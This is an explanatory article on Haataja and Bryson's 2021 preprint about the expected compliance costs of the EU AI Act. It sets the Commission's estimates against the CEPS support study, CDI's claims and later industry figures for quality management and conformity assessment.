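# Haataja and Bryson on the Expected Compliance Costs of the EU AI Act

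## The paper and the draft law it examined

*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* is a short preprint by Meeri Haataja, who heads a Finnish software company, and Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin. They posted it on 27 August 2021 on SocArXiv, an online archive where social scientists share papers before journal publication. It concerns the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the law in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the national governments adopted an amended version in 2024. The cost of the draft law was already in dispute when the preprint appeared. The Center for Data Innovation (CDI), a US policy centre, had estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

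Haataja and Bryson asked the narrower question of what a single organisation would have to pay. They looked at two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses such a system in its work. They left the effect on the wider economy "for later". Most of the preprint explains and criticises the Commission's own cost estimates. A smaller part responds to CDI, and the preprint ends with a list of topics that the Commission should work out further. For their figures, Haataja and Bryson relied on two documents that the Commission published in April 2021.

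Haataja and Bryson gave two reasons for studying the costs of a law about health, safety and fundamental rights. The first was that organisations turn legal requirements into action plans only when they have a sound financial analysis. The second was that costing a rule step by step can reveal assumptions and incoherences that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The preprint addresses the narrower question of cost per system, so comparing it with CDI's headline total for Europe would also require an estimate of how many systems the law covers. It is directly comparable with CDI's other claim, that a small firm could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

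### What the draft required, and of whom

The draft sorts AI by what people use it for. Haataja and Bryson's longer article, *Reflections on the EU's AI Act and How We Could Make It Even Better* (2022), describes four levels of risk. The draft bans uses at the top level, such as social scoring by public authorities. Most of the duties apply to the next level, high-risk uses. Limited-risk systems are those that interact with people, and the main duty for these is to tell people they are dealing with AI. All other AI, the great majority, counts as minimal risk and gets no new rules.

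A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product or because its use is listed in an annex to the draft. The annex covers particular uses within biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, gives the example of education, where only systems that assess students or determine access to education are high-risk. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), CDI's parent organisation, described the high-risk category more broadly, as any use that affects users' rights or safety. Its summary of the draft also has three categories instead of four, omitting the minimal level where most AI belongs.

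For a high-risk system the draft sets requirements of five kinds:

- the quality of the training data
- documentation and record-keeping
- information for those who will use the system
- human oversight
- robustness and accuracy

The provider bears most of this. It must also run a quality management system (QMS), meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It must register the AI system in an EU database and keep monitoring its performance after sale. Before any sale, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), most providers would do this check themselves. An outside body would do it for safety components of products that already undergo such checks, and for systems that identify people remotely in public places by their biometric features.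 Providers of these biometric systems could still do the check themselves if they followed harmonised standards, the European technical standards that create a presumption of compliance. Tech Monitor reported that fines for breaking the rules would reach €30 million or 6% of annual turnover.

Deployers have less to do than providers. They must use the system as the provider instructs, exercise human oversight, keep the automatic logs and monitor the system in operation (Haataja and Bryson 2023, *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*). The 2021 draft called them "users", a word Haataja and Bryson avoided because it also suggests the person at the screen. The division between providers and deployers matters for any estimate of costs because many organisations buy their AI. In a 2020 survey for the Commission, which Haataja and Bryson cite, 60% of organisations said they bought software or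 systems ready for use. Such an organisation would normally be a deployer under the law, and would pay for the provider's duties only through the purchase price.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) says that organisations with no high-risk AI would "not have to incur any costs". This is slightly oversimplified, because the same summary mentions transparency duties for some systems below the high-risk level. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on how EU rules might spread abroad, notes that the Commission's estimates leave out these duties, but acknowledges that they probably cost little.

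### Two documents with different costs

The Commission published two cost analyses with the draft. In their abstract, Haataja and Bryson insist most on keeping the two apart, which they call "critical".

The first is the support study, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) at CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. For each of the five kinds of requirement, they listed the activities a firm would have to carry out, took the time for each from standard tables of the German statistical office, and converted it into money. They then presented the results to experts and industry representatives at two workshops. Since the final text of the draft was still uncertain, they costed the requirements as the Commission had sketched them in a 2020 policy paper. According to a notice at the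 front, the study reflects only its authors' views and the Commission does not guarantee its data.

The second document is the impact assessment, which Commission staff wrote to accompany the draft. They took their cost estimates from the support study and then decided which of those costs to attribute to the law.

| Cost | Support study (Renda and colleagues) | Impact assessment (European Commission) |
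|---|---|---|
| Data, documentation, information | Part of the cost of each system | Part of the provider's cost |
| Robustness and accuracy | Part of the cost of each system | A cost only for firms that fall short of standard business practice |
| Human oversight | Part of the cost of each system | A running cost of the deployer, where it arises at all |
| Setting up a QMS | Priced separately, with yearly upkeep | No figure; firms that face outside assessment presumably have one already |

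These choices account for much of the gap between the two sets of figures. The support study's figure is about €29,000 per system before deducting the cost of what firms do anyway, while the impact assessment's is €6,000 to €7,000 for the provider after such a deduction. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* gives the share of development costs as up to 17% for the support study and 6–10% for the impact assessment, which includes the cost of checking compliance.

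CDI confused the Commission's impact assessment with the support study. Haataja and Bryson list this among "a number of things apparently missed" in CDI's report. CEPS later added that CDI attributed its figures throughout to the impact assessment but cited page numbers that exist only in the support study. Ben Mueller, who wrote the CDI report, repeated the attribution when he defended his numbers to Tech Monitor, quoting a cost for setting up a QMS that comes from the support study. According to Tech Monitor's account, a Commission official who accused CDI of mixing up the documents also misdescribed the support study as one requested from the European Investment Bank.

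The mix-up matters mainly because it led to the false claim that the Commission itself had predicted the higher costs. It matters less for the size of the costs, since a figure from the support study is no less accurate for being credited to the wrong document, and the Commission's omissions are judgements about how firms behave, which may or may not hold. Renda and colleagues were more worried about quality management than the Commission was. They expected that many firms in lightly regulated industries might have to make a substantial one-off investment, "effectively setting up an entry barrier". The impact assessment leaves this out, so the advice to treat the documents separately is as awkward for the Commission as it is for CDI.

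The Commission answered that most of the firms concerned already fall under product safety law and have a QMS. An official told Tech Monitor that a company building one from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case". Commission staff also said that including the cost would be "misleading", according to *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), an article on ITIF's website. This argument is the Commission's. Haataja and Bryson say more loosely in their 2022 article that the cost depends on how well an organisation has prepared. Those with established data protection practices could adapt them fairly easily, while the law would push some others to introduce risk management "that is long overdue".

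### The dispute and its parties

The Commission published the draft and the impact assessment on 21 April 2021. CDI's report followed in late July. In the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller added that compliance costs would cut investment in AI by almost 20%. The Commission called the findings flawed. Haataja and Bryson posted their preprint on 27 August, and CEPS published its rebuttal on 24 September, about two months after CDI's report. The longer article came out in March 2022 in a journal of Competition Policy International, a competition law publisher. The preprint's abstract already refers to this article, and Haataja and Bryson later dated its analysis to August 2021, so it is not really a later stage of the argument.

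Haataja, like the other parties, had a stake. She is chief executive and co-founder of Saidot, which sells a software platform for managing AI risks and compliance. The OECD's *Saidot* entry mentions ready-made templates and controls for the AI Act itself, so the law creates demand for the company's product. She also chaired the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meeri Haataja* page. In the 2022 article, Haataja and Bryson write that small firms will probably gain more from "technological compliance tools" than from ad hoc advice by national authorities. That may well be true, but Haataja has a commercial interest in the claim because her company sells such tools.

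Bryson's tie to the AI Act is different, because she wrote about the cost of a law that she had helped to shape and thought good. In *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), she describes advising on the Act from its earliest stages and calls the law "rock-solid".

ITIF describes CDI as one of its centres on its *Center for Data Innovation* page, and Tech Monitor calls ITIF pro-industry. The preprint's abstract calls CDI a "high-profile US lobbyist". ITIF's current donor list, *Our Supporters*, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Better evidence for 2021 is The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with 'warnings'* (2021), a hostile opinion piece that named policy and government-affairs staff of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook among ITIF's board members. Mueller told Tech Monitor that he did not oppose all regulation. He saw "no urgent need to rush to regulate",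 since EU law already covers labour rights, discrimination and abuse of market power, and he preferred rules that hold the operators of AI systems accountable for the results.

CEPS was defending its own work. It had carried out the support study with its partners under a framework contract with DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. This gave it a reason to side with its client, but also made it the party best able to explain where CDI's numbers came from. In its rebuttal, CEPS concedes that reasonable arguments could put the cost of the final law higher or lower, and that researchers might challenge its assumption about the share of high-risk AI.

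### The authors' verdict

In their 2022 article, Haataja and Bryson write that most of the Commission's estimates "look reasonable and in line with our practical experience". They mention discussions with organisations that deploy AI in the high-risk areas but give no cost data from them. The article's cost tables take all their figures for compliance and outside assessment from the Commission's impact assessment. Haataja and Bryson's agreement with the Commission is therefore the opinion of informed practitioners on its figures, not a second measurement. The tables also omit the cost of setting up a quality management system, although the text says that the price of outside assessment assumes the provider already has one in place and audited.

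Haataja and Bryson qualified their approval, warning that costs could become disproportionately high if lawmakers extended outside assessment beyond the few systems for which the draft required it. Two years after the draft, they saw something like this happening. They still considered the burden in the Commission's text "rather light-weight" compared with that in other sectors, but they objected to amendments then before the European Parliament. These would have made deployers assess the effect of each high-risk system on fundamental rights before using it, consult outside groups and notify the authorities. Haataja and Bryson wrote that if such requirements brought many more operators under serious obligations, costs would rise "enormously" and fewer organisations would comply. They asked for an impact assessment of the amendments.

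## The cost of making one AI system comply

Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model to calculate the cost of each task from the time it takes and an hourly wage. The model is a Dutch method for measuring the burden of rules, and the Commission and nearly all EU governments have adopted it. The times are those of a normally efficient firm, and the hourly wage is the same for every task. The cost of extra staff and purchases is added to the total.

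### From minutes to €29,277

Take record-keeping. The provider has to document how it built and tested the system, and show the records to the authorities if they ask. Renda and colleagues split this duty into six tasks. They gave no time to recording the training data, because they had counted that work under another requirement. For the rest they allowed:

- 23 minutes for storing the datasets
- 215 for describing the programming and training methods
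- 875 for describing how the finished system works
- 338 for making records available on request
- 780 for protecting confidential information

Record-keeping takes an estimated 2,231 minutes in total, or about 37 hours. At €32 an hour, Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector, the work costs €1,190. Firms that commented on the estimates said they would need a trained data officer, whom several products could share. Renda and colleagues therefore added a twentieth of the officer's yearly salary, €3,200, which brings the cost of record-keeping to €4,390.

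They treated the other four requirements in the same way:

| Requirement | Minutes | Labour at €32 an hour | Staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
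| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The timed tasks take 343 hours but make up only 37% of the total. The largest part is €12,800 a year for a fifth of a full-time salary, split between a data officer and a data scientist. These staffing fractions are assumptions. Outside security testers account for €5,000, although the paper's note on this item lists 30 hours at €200 an hour, which would be €6,000. The remaining €500 pays for monitoring software.

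Renda and colleagues divided the compliance cost of €29,277 by a project value of €170,000, which gives 17%. They based the project value on price guides from the websites of marketing and software firms, which listed custom AI systems at $100,000 to $300,000. They thought the exact value hardly mattered because they had asked experts to judge the compliance cost in relation to it. A €340,000 project counts as two units and costs twice as much to make compliant, while a project worth less than €170,000 counts as a fraction of a unit. This makes it easy to add up costs across a whole market, but the 17% is a weak guide for cheap systems, because reading the rules and describing a system's purpose probably take about as long for a €20,000 project as for a €300,000 one.

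Most of the experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues replied that these experts worked in the richer EU economies, and kept the EU average. Because the salaries are based on the same rate, raising it by half would bring the total to about €41,000, or 24% of the project's price if that price stayed the same.

The sum omits several costs. Renda and colleagues listed buying more data, to make a training set broad enough, and redesigning a system so that people can understand it, but they did not estimate the cost of either. They also left out legal advice, which they found costs €250 to €1,600 an hour, so ten hours would add €2,500 to €16,000. Many companies told them they would need such advice for all their compliance work. The five items also exclude the provider's duty to keep monitoring a system after sale.

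The Commission calls the result "the theoretical maximum of costs" because the method assumes that a firm has to take every measure from scratch. But such a firm would pay more than €29,277 if it also hired a lawyer and bought data.

The training-data item is doubtful for a different reason. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, Haataja and Bryson (2022) called the draft's demand for datasets "free of bias" completely implausible, since even complete data reflect the world's biases. They wanted the law to ask for documented diligence and proportionate effort. The €2,763 pays for 86 hours of reasonable effort, so it fits their preferred rule better than the draft's, which can't be priced because no dataset meets it.

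### From €29,277 to €6,000–7,000

The European Commission started from the same five amounts. It left out the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, reasoning that a firm must make sure its product works in any case, and assigned the €7,764 for human oversight to the deployer. The provider's remaining costs, for data, documentation and information, total €10,780, which the Commission rounded to "around €10 000". It then counted only two thirds of this sum, to allow for work that firms would do anyway, which gave €6,000–7,000 "by 2025".

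Robustness and oversight together make up 63% of the support study's total. The Commission did not dispute how long any task takes.

Haataja and Bryson repeat the Commission's statement that the provider's cost is 4–5% of a typical €170,000 project. The cost is about €6,000–7,000, which is actually 3.5–4.1% of that amount. The error is too small to affect their view that most of these estimates fit their practical experience.

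Whether the cost comes once or every year matters more. Renda and colleagues describe the €29,277 as an annual cost, while the Commission treats its figure as a fixed cost of developing each new application. Neither description fits every item, because a firm reads the rules once but pays the data officer every year. Over five years, that share of the officer's salary alone comes to €16,000. Haataja and Bryson name keeping the documentation up to date over a product's life as one of the main challenges for organisations, but the Commission's figures include no cost to the provider for this upkeep.

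The Commission moved the whole cost of human oversight to deployers, and estimated it at €5,000–8,000 a year, or about a tenth of a full-time post, where the use calls for such oversight. This is reasonable for what Renda and colleagues had priced under this heading, which was mainly staff, training and monitoring software. But providers have to build the controls that make oversight possible, such as a stop button, and the Commission's estimate for them includes no oversight cost. Renda and colleagues listed a possible redesign of the system among the "key unknowns" and did not price it.

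The move also changes how often the cost arises. To explain their method, Renda and colleagues imagine a developer who sells one system to three companies for €50,000 each. These sales amount to slightly less than one €170,000 unit, so oversight would cost about €6,900 in all. If each company instead pays the €5,000–8,000 a year that the Commission estimates, the total is €15,000–24,000 a year, or 10–16% of the purchase price. Oversight of a system with many users could therefore cost the deployers far more than it would cost the provider.

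### What firms would do anyway

The business-as-usual factor is the part of a compliance cost that a firm would incur even without the law. Cost assessments normally subtract it, and CEPS stressed that the 17% applies in full only to companies that do not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS criticized Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) for, among other things, using the 17% without any deduction.

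The deduction rests on little evidence. Renda and colleagues based it on an index of how heavily 17 sectors use data, not on a count of firms that already met the requirements. They assumed that sectors which use more data are better prepared, and that the best-prepared sector, IT, would save at most half the cost. They then scaled the other sectors' savings in proportion to their data use. Transport is about 11% as data-intensive as IT, so it saves 5.6%. The average saving across all sectors is 9%, which would leave a cost of about €26,600.

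To project the factor forward, they assumed that the other sectors would gradually catch up with IT. This raised the average saving to 36% in 2025 and brought the cost down to €18,629, or 11% of the project. They reasoned that companies would learn from experience and become familiar with their obligations. The Commission gave a similar reason for its own discount, expecting a "steep learning curve" as firms combined legal checks with their ordinary testing. Such learning may well make compliance cheaper, but it is not business as usual, because without the law firms would not be learning to comply with it.

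Renda and colleagues expected the law in 2022 and the biggest adjustment in 2023, but the law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. If firms learn at the pace the two documents assume, the lower costs will come some years after 2025.

The Commission may also have counted the same normal practice twice. It removed the whole robustness item as normal practice, then took a third off the remaining items. A 36% discount on all five items would come to about €10,650, almost exactly the cost of the robustness item alone. The similar size of the two discounts suggests that the Commission borrowed its third from the support study. If so, it applied an average saving for all five requirements to only three of them, after removing the one that firms were most likely to be meeting. Moving oversight to the deployer and discounting the other four items by 36% would give the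 provider a cost of about €13,700, or 8% of the project, which is twice the Commission's figure.

The Commission's argument that products have to work anyway is sound for the cheapest part of the robustness item but weak for most of the money. The accuracy tasks cost only €643, and a firm that sells a working product surely does most of them. The robustness tasks cost €1,283 and include tests for flaws in the model and for inputs designed to fool it, some of which careful developers would do anyway. Security accounts for another €5,608, nearly all of it for the outside testers, whom many firms would not hire voluntarily. The last €3,200 is for a data scientist's time, which Renda and colleagues added to check the development against the requirements and keep test records for the conformity assessment. Firms would have little reason to pay for that without the law.

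Mueller told Tech Monitor that if firms already did these things, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". A Commission spokesperson replied that fundamental rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies and other actors".

The reply partly answers Mueller's objection. Some firms test their systems properly and others do not, and a law can bind the careless ones at little cost to the careful. But the objection still limits how the Commission can use its low figure of €6,000–7,000. That figure applies to firms that already comply, whose products the law would change least, so the public gains little from regulating them. The gains come from firms that fall short, and the Commission's own tables give a higher cost for them of about €21,500 before any discount (€10,780 for data, documentation and information plus €10,733 for robustness), or 13% of the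 project's cost.

The Commission expected the true cost to be even lower. Its discount was for an average AI application, and it argued that firms with high-risk applications would take above-average care anyway because parts of the public are sceptical or hostile. The support study's index provides little evidence for this. Education and health, which include some of the high-risk uses, score only 14% of the IT sector's level, which means a saving of 7%. The index measures data use rather than caution, so it cannot be used to refute the Commission's argument. It also does not cover policing, migration or the courts, where public suspicion of AI may be strongest.

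### Checks on the estimates

Before the European Commission published its cost figures, its Regulatory Scrutiny Board examined two drafts of the impact assessment (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2021). After a meeting in December 2020, the Board gave the first draft a negative opinion for three shortcomings: unclear policy options, an unclear relation to other AI initiatives such as planned liability rules, and its treatment of costs. The Board found that the draft did not clearly show the relative costs for the kinds of AI that the law would regulate. It also could not tell whether fixed costs might keep small firms out of the market.

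The second opinion was positive and allowed the work to go ahead, but the Board still had one reservation, about costs. It thought the draft neither justified its cost levels clearly nor gave sources for them, and asked for a detailed discussion of where and why the costs deviated from the support study. Haataja and Bryson made a similar point later that year. The published impact assessment names the support study as its source and gives reasons for setting aside robustness and moving oversight. The amounts are the same as in the draft that the Board saw, at €6,000–7,000 per application for compliance and €5,000–8,000 for the recurring cost.

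The Board found that it could not judge the costs. This is a criticism of the Commission's reasoning, and it leaves open whether the true figure is higher or lower.

The GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018, offers a rough comparison because firms have already had to comply with it. The European Commission cited a survey in which 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on GDPR compliance in the first year, and 16% more than €50,000. A 2013 forecast, which Renda and colleagues list among their sources, had put the cost for an average firm of this size at €3,000–7,200 a year. First-year spending isn't directly comparable with a yearly average, and the Commission warned that GDPR costs fall on a whole firm while AI Act costs arise per product. Still, the comparison is a reason to expect the first years to cost more than a long-run estimate. Voss (2022),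 a member of the European Parliament, wrote that the Commission had calculated what the GDPR's common rules would save businesses but not what compliance would cost them.

Later work has partly reused the 2021 numbers. The consultancy Intellera (2022) set out to estimate the costs for small and medium-sized firms by "building on the seminal work" of the support study. Its estimate therefore cannot be an independent check on the study's figures for minutes and wages.

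Experience with the law suggests that costs will be higher than the 2021 estimates. In a 2026 text amending the AI Act, the Council of the European Union states that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected". It blames the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. Such delays could make both 2021 estimates too low. Renda and colleagues assumed that the industry had already adjusted to the new rules, and considered it "almost futile" to estimate the one-off cost of that adjustment. The Commission expected harmonised standards to save small firms from having to develop good practices on their own.

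The Council's phrase cannot be converted into hours or euros. To replace the assumed minutes with measured ones, researchers would have to time the work in firms that have made a high-risk system comply, and find out how much of that work the firms were doing before. Nobody could have done this in 2021, when the law was still a draft.

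## The cost of quality management and outside assessment for small firms

The €29,277 estimate and the Commission's lower one both cover work on a single AI system. The provider's quality management system (QMS) can cost a small firm several times as much. *Expert discusses implications of EU AI Act 'high risk' provisions*, published by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff in health care, quotes the Act's requirement for "written policies, procedures and instructions", including a compliance strategy. The firm must also train its staff to follow these procedures.

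Most of the cost of a quality management system (QMS) is per firm rather than per AI system, because the same procedures apply to every AI system the firm builds. Renda and colleagues expected a firm with a certified QMS to pay relatively little to certify another product.

### The support study's prices

The figures come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips. Cobbaert described a firm of 100 employees that launches one medical device in the EU. A notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out outside assessments, audits the firm's quality management system and reviews the device's documents.

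| One-off cost | Firm without a QMS | Firm with a QMS |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the QMS | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Training staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Audit of the QMS | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Audit of the security system | €32,550 | €32,550 |
| QMS documents for the assessor | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documents for the product | €10,000–30,000 | €10,000–30,000 |
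| Review of the product's documents | €3,000–7,500 | €3,000–7,500 |
| Total | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |

For a second product, the firm without a QMS pays again only for the last two items, €13,000–37,500. The other items, about nine tenths of the total, don't recur. The firm also pays €71,400 a year to stay compliant: €62,400 for a full-time employee to maintain the QMS and €9,000 for a yearly audit.

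This estimate is one expert's account of one hypothetical firm. Renda and colleagues presented it at a workshop, where six of the 11 respondents considered it the most realistic estimate. The law doesn't require the information security system, but Renda and colleagues included it because they expected it to become best practice, as in medical devices. They left out the income a firm loses while it waits for its certificate.

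### How CDI reached €400,000

In CDI's press release, Mueller wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. The top of the support study's range plus a year's upkeep is close to the €400,000 figure (€330,050 + €71,400 = €401,450). For this to be 40% of profits, the firm must make a profit of about €1 million, or 10% of turnover.

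CEPS objected that its original numbers were different and guessed that CDI had added two of them. The objection is weak because the support study also adds them, putting the cost of setting up and maintaining a QMS and examining one product at €264,400–401,450. The sum is a fair maximum for the first year, but it combines a one-off cost with a yearly one, and the press release doesn't mention that the cost falls after that. From the second year, the firm would pay €71,400 a year, or about 7% of its profit. Averaged over five years, the cost is about €137,000 a year, or 14%.

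CDI also used a cost for the wrong size of firm. The €401,450 is for a firm with 100 employees, but CDI defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. Renda and colleagues had already adjusted for size by treating half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and the other half as varying with the number of staff. For 50 employees, they estimated €216,000–319,000 in the first year, which would be at most 32% of CDI's assumed profit.

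Under the same formula, a firm of ten people would pay €177,000–252,000, or up to €25,000 per employee, compared with €4,000 in the firm of 100. The formula probably overstates the cost for very small firms, since it includes the cost of a full-time compliance officer even for a firm of ten. But a firm can't shrink its procedures in proportion to its staff, so the smallest providers would still pay the most per employee.

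CDI's figure is too low in one respect, because it omits the €29,277 for making the AI system itself comply, although some of the documentation work is included in both sums. The press release also applies the €400,000 to a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system, but as CEPS pointed out, only providers need a QMS.

### Which firms would have to start from scratch

A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 estimate came from an expert on medical devices and was the maximum for a firm that had to introduce a quality management system (QMS) from nothing. Firms that already had a QMS under product safety law would face no additional costs, and the Commission thought most firms were in this position. How well this argument holds depends on the kind of firm.

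By the support study's estimates, a medical-device maker with 100 employees and a certified QMS would still pay €117,750–174,800, so the Commission's own commissioned research contradicts the claim of "no additional costs". That range is probably too high, because such a firm is likely to have an information security system already. Without the cost of that system and its audit, the range falls to €55,200–112,250. The European Commission also planned to check the AI requirements within the assessments that these products already undergo. If that added no audit days, the firm would pay only €22,650–47,150. Renda and colleagues describe the yearly upkeep as indistinguishable from normal practice in a firm that already has a QMS, but they still count the full €71,400.

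Some small makers of medical software have to set up their first certified quality management system, but the EU's medical device rules already require this, so they would bear the cost even without the AI Act.

The Commission's reply does not fit a start-up with 50 employees that sells software for ranking job applicants. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so the firm needs a QMS, but no product safety law has made it build one. It may assess its own system, which saves it the auditors' fees. Applying the support study's size formula to what remains gives:

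- €60,000–120,000 to set up the QMS
- €800 for training
- €7,500–22,500 for the product's documents
- €62,400 for the compliance officer

The first year would therefore cost about €131,000–206,000, at most half of CDI's figure. The Commission's estimate for the same firm is €6,000–7,000 for compliance and nothing for verification. Its reasons for leaving out the QMS apply only to firms that face outside assessment, which are makers of regulated products and sellers of remote biometric identification. The Commission presumed that these sellers have a QMS because no customer would risk its reputation on a system without quality control. Most providers outside product safety law assess themselves, and the Commission gave no such reason for them.

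The start-up's cost could be lower than estimated, because well-run software firms may already have part of a QMS and the set-up price comes from an industry with unusually demanding rules. It could also be higher, because a firm that stores applicants' personal data may well need the information security system too.

Mueller told Tech Monitor that if most firms already had a quality management system, the law would favour incumbents and make it much harder for newcomers to enter the market. If the Commission believed that firms would bear no such costs, he said, it should offer to reimburse them. A spokesperson pointed to the Commission's plan for supporting AI investment and helping new firms comply.

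The argument that the cost of a quality management system (QMS) favours incumbents is weak for medical devices, where a newcomer needs a QMS anyway. It is much stronger for recruitment software, where an established vendor can spread the cost of one QMS over many products and customers. Some of Renda and colleagues' interviewees thought they might avoid regulated AI altogether. Workshop participants suggested that small firms share the cost of a QMS through a common platform, or that governments subsidise testing, as Singapore does.

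The Commission concluded that the rules would not create a barrier to entry for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). It compared its cost estimate of €6,000–7,000 with the value that an average SME adds in a year, which is €174,000, or €69,000 for firms with fewer than ten staff. The conclusion is hard to sustain once the cost of a quality management system (QMS) is included. The fixed part of the set-up cost alone is at least €40,000, more than half the value that an average firm in the smallest group adds in a year.

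### The price of outside assessment

Haataja and Bryson repeat the Commission's estimate that outside assessment costs €3,000–7,500 per system if the provider already has an audited quality management system. This covers a notified body's review of the system's documents, which takes one to two and a half days.

The audit that the figure assumes is the larger expense. The Commission priced it at €1,000 to €2,000 a day but did not estimate how many days it would take. At €1,550 a day, the support study's amounts imply an audit of 21 to 42 days.

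This supports Haataja and Bryson's warning that costs could become disproportionate if lawmakers extended outside assessment. If the recruitment start-up had to use a notified body, the QMS audit, document review and yearly audit would add about €36,000–63,000 to its first-year costs, by the support study's formula. The document review, the only part that the €3,000–7,500 figure covers, would be less than a tenth of that.

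The Commission's figure also looks low against its own comparisons. It cites about €25,000 for the assessment of a laptop, €25,000–40,000 for French and Dutch cybersecurity certificates, and an average of €275,000 under the EU's machinery rules. These products differ too much from software for the amounts to apply directly. Renda and colleagues also estimated that an outside examination of a single AI system, without relying on a QMS, would cost €16,800. Experts at their workshop warned that testing could cost more than assumed in the study because there were no common procedures for testing AI.

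BSI, a British certification company, charges €4,356 a day to review an AI system's documents, data and models, with a minimum of three days, according to its price list, *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). The review therefore costs at least €13,068, nearly twice the top of the Commission's range. Small firms get 15% off, which lowers the minimum to about €11,100. New clients with up to ten sites also pay an application fee of €6,535.

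BSI charges €2,390 a day for the quality management system (QMS) audit. If the audit took as long as the support study's figures imply, it would cost €50,000–100,000 before any discount, though a firm with a mature QMS or existing certificates may need fewer days. Inflation explains some of the rise in cost since 2021. The daily rate comes from one company's price list, and BSI could not yet sell the service in October 2025 because it was still seeking designation as a notified body for the AI Act.

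### Later estimates of what firms pay

Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act*, the Intellera report on costs for SMEs, modelled an imaginary AI provider with 150 staff, 50 of them developers, and revenues of €23.2 million. They calculated its costs in four ways:

| Method | Total cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Support study's rate applied to the firm's AI sales | €3,977,779 | 17.3% |
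| The same rate applied to research and development | €610,947 | 2.7% |
| Compliance activities and software priced directly | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| The same, with help from EU-backed support centres | €229,444 | 1.0% |

The highest estimate for this firm is 17 times the lowest. The first method treats every €170,000 of revenue as another AI system, which gives the firm about 136 systems to make compliant. Pellegrino and colleagues rightly objected that revenue also includes customer support and other services that have little to do with compliance. Their preferred figure of €301,200 would be about 13% of profit at the 10% margin that CDI assumed. They left out the cost of a risk management system to stay comparable with the support study. They tested the approach with several SMEs but asked for further research to validate the model.

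For *European AI Standards*, a study linked to the German AI Association, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that intended to meet the high-risk standards, including the French AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They reported "significant annual costs". In the opinion piece *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, cites the study for an operating cost of €300,000 a year, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

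That is four times the support study's yearly upkeep cost. But the standards were still drafts when Kilian and colleagues held their interviews, so the firms were forecasting costs. The sample of 23, which ranges from start-ups to large corporations, is also too small and varied to show what a typical small firm would pay. Kilian is on the board of the association, whose members would gain from lighter rules, and runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems and would gain from demand for testing.

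Bonefeld-Dahl uses the €300,000 to argue that a firm with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. The upper figure appears to be the sum of €300,000, €200,000 and €100,000. Since the last two already add up to the first, the total may include the same money twice. Bonefeld-Dahl also treats a yearly cost as an initial one.

The lower figure is the support study's €319,000 for a firm of 50 without a QMS. Bonefeld-Dahl applies it to makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, sectors that the same article says have the world's strictest product rules. These firms are the most likely to have a QMS already, and the support study's first-year figure for firms with one is €159,000–202,000. The article also repeats CDI's "up to 40% of profits". Five years on, an industry argument about the Act therefore still relied partly on Cobbaert's imagined firm.

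Bonefeld-Dahl offers newer evidence about one manufacturer, whose production lines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but dropped the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. None of the cost estimates includes losses of this kind, and a single case from a trade association doesn't show how common they are.

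*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. The interviewed companies valued a single European framework for its common standards and level playing field. Some firms with high-risk systems had trouble getting the information they needed for compliance, especially when they built on open-source models. The support study's list has no item for this difficulty because Cobbaert's firm documents its own product.

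### Late standards

When a provider follows harmonised standards, the authorities have to prove that its system breaks the rules, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on standardisation. Without the standards, each firm must work out what an adequate quality management system or test looks like, and may have to redo the work when the standards are published. Providers of remote biometric identification face a more definite cost, because they must pay a notified body until standards are available.

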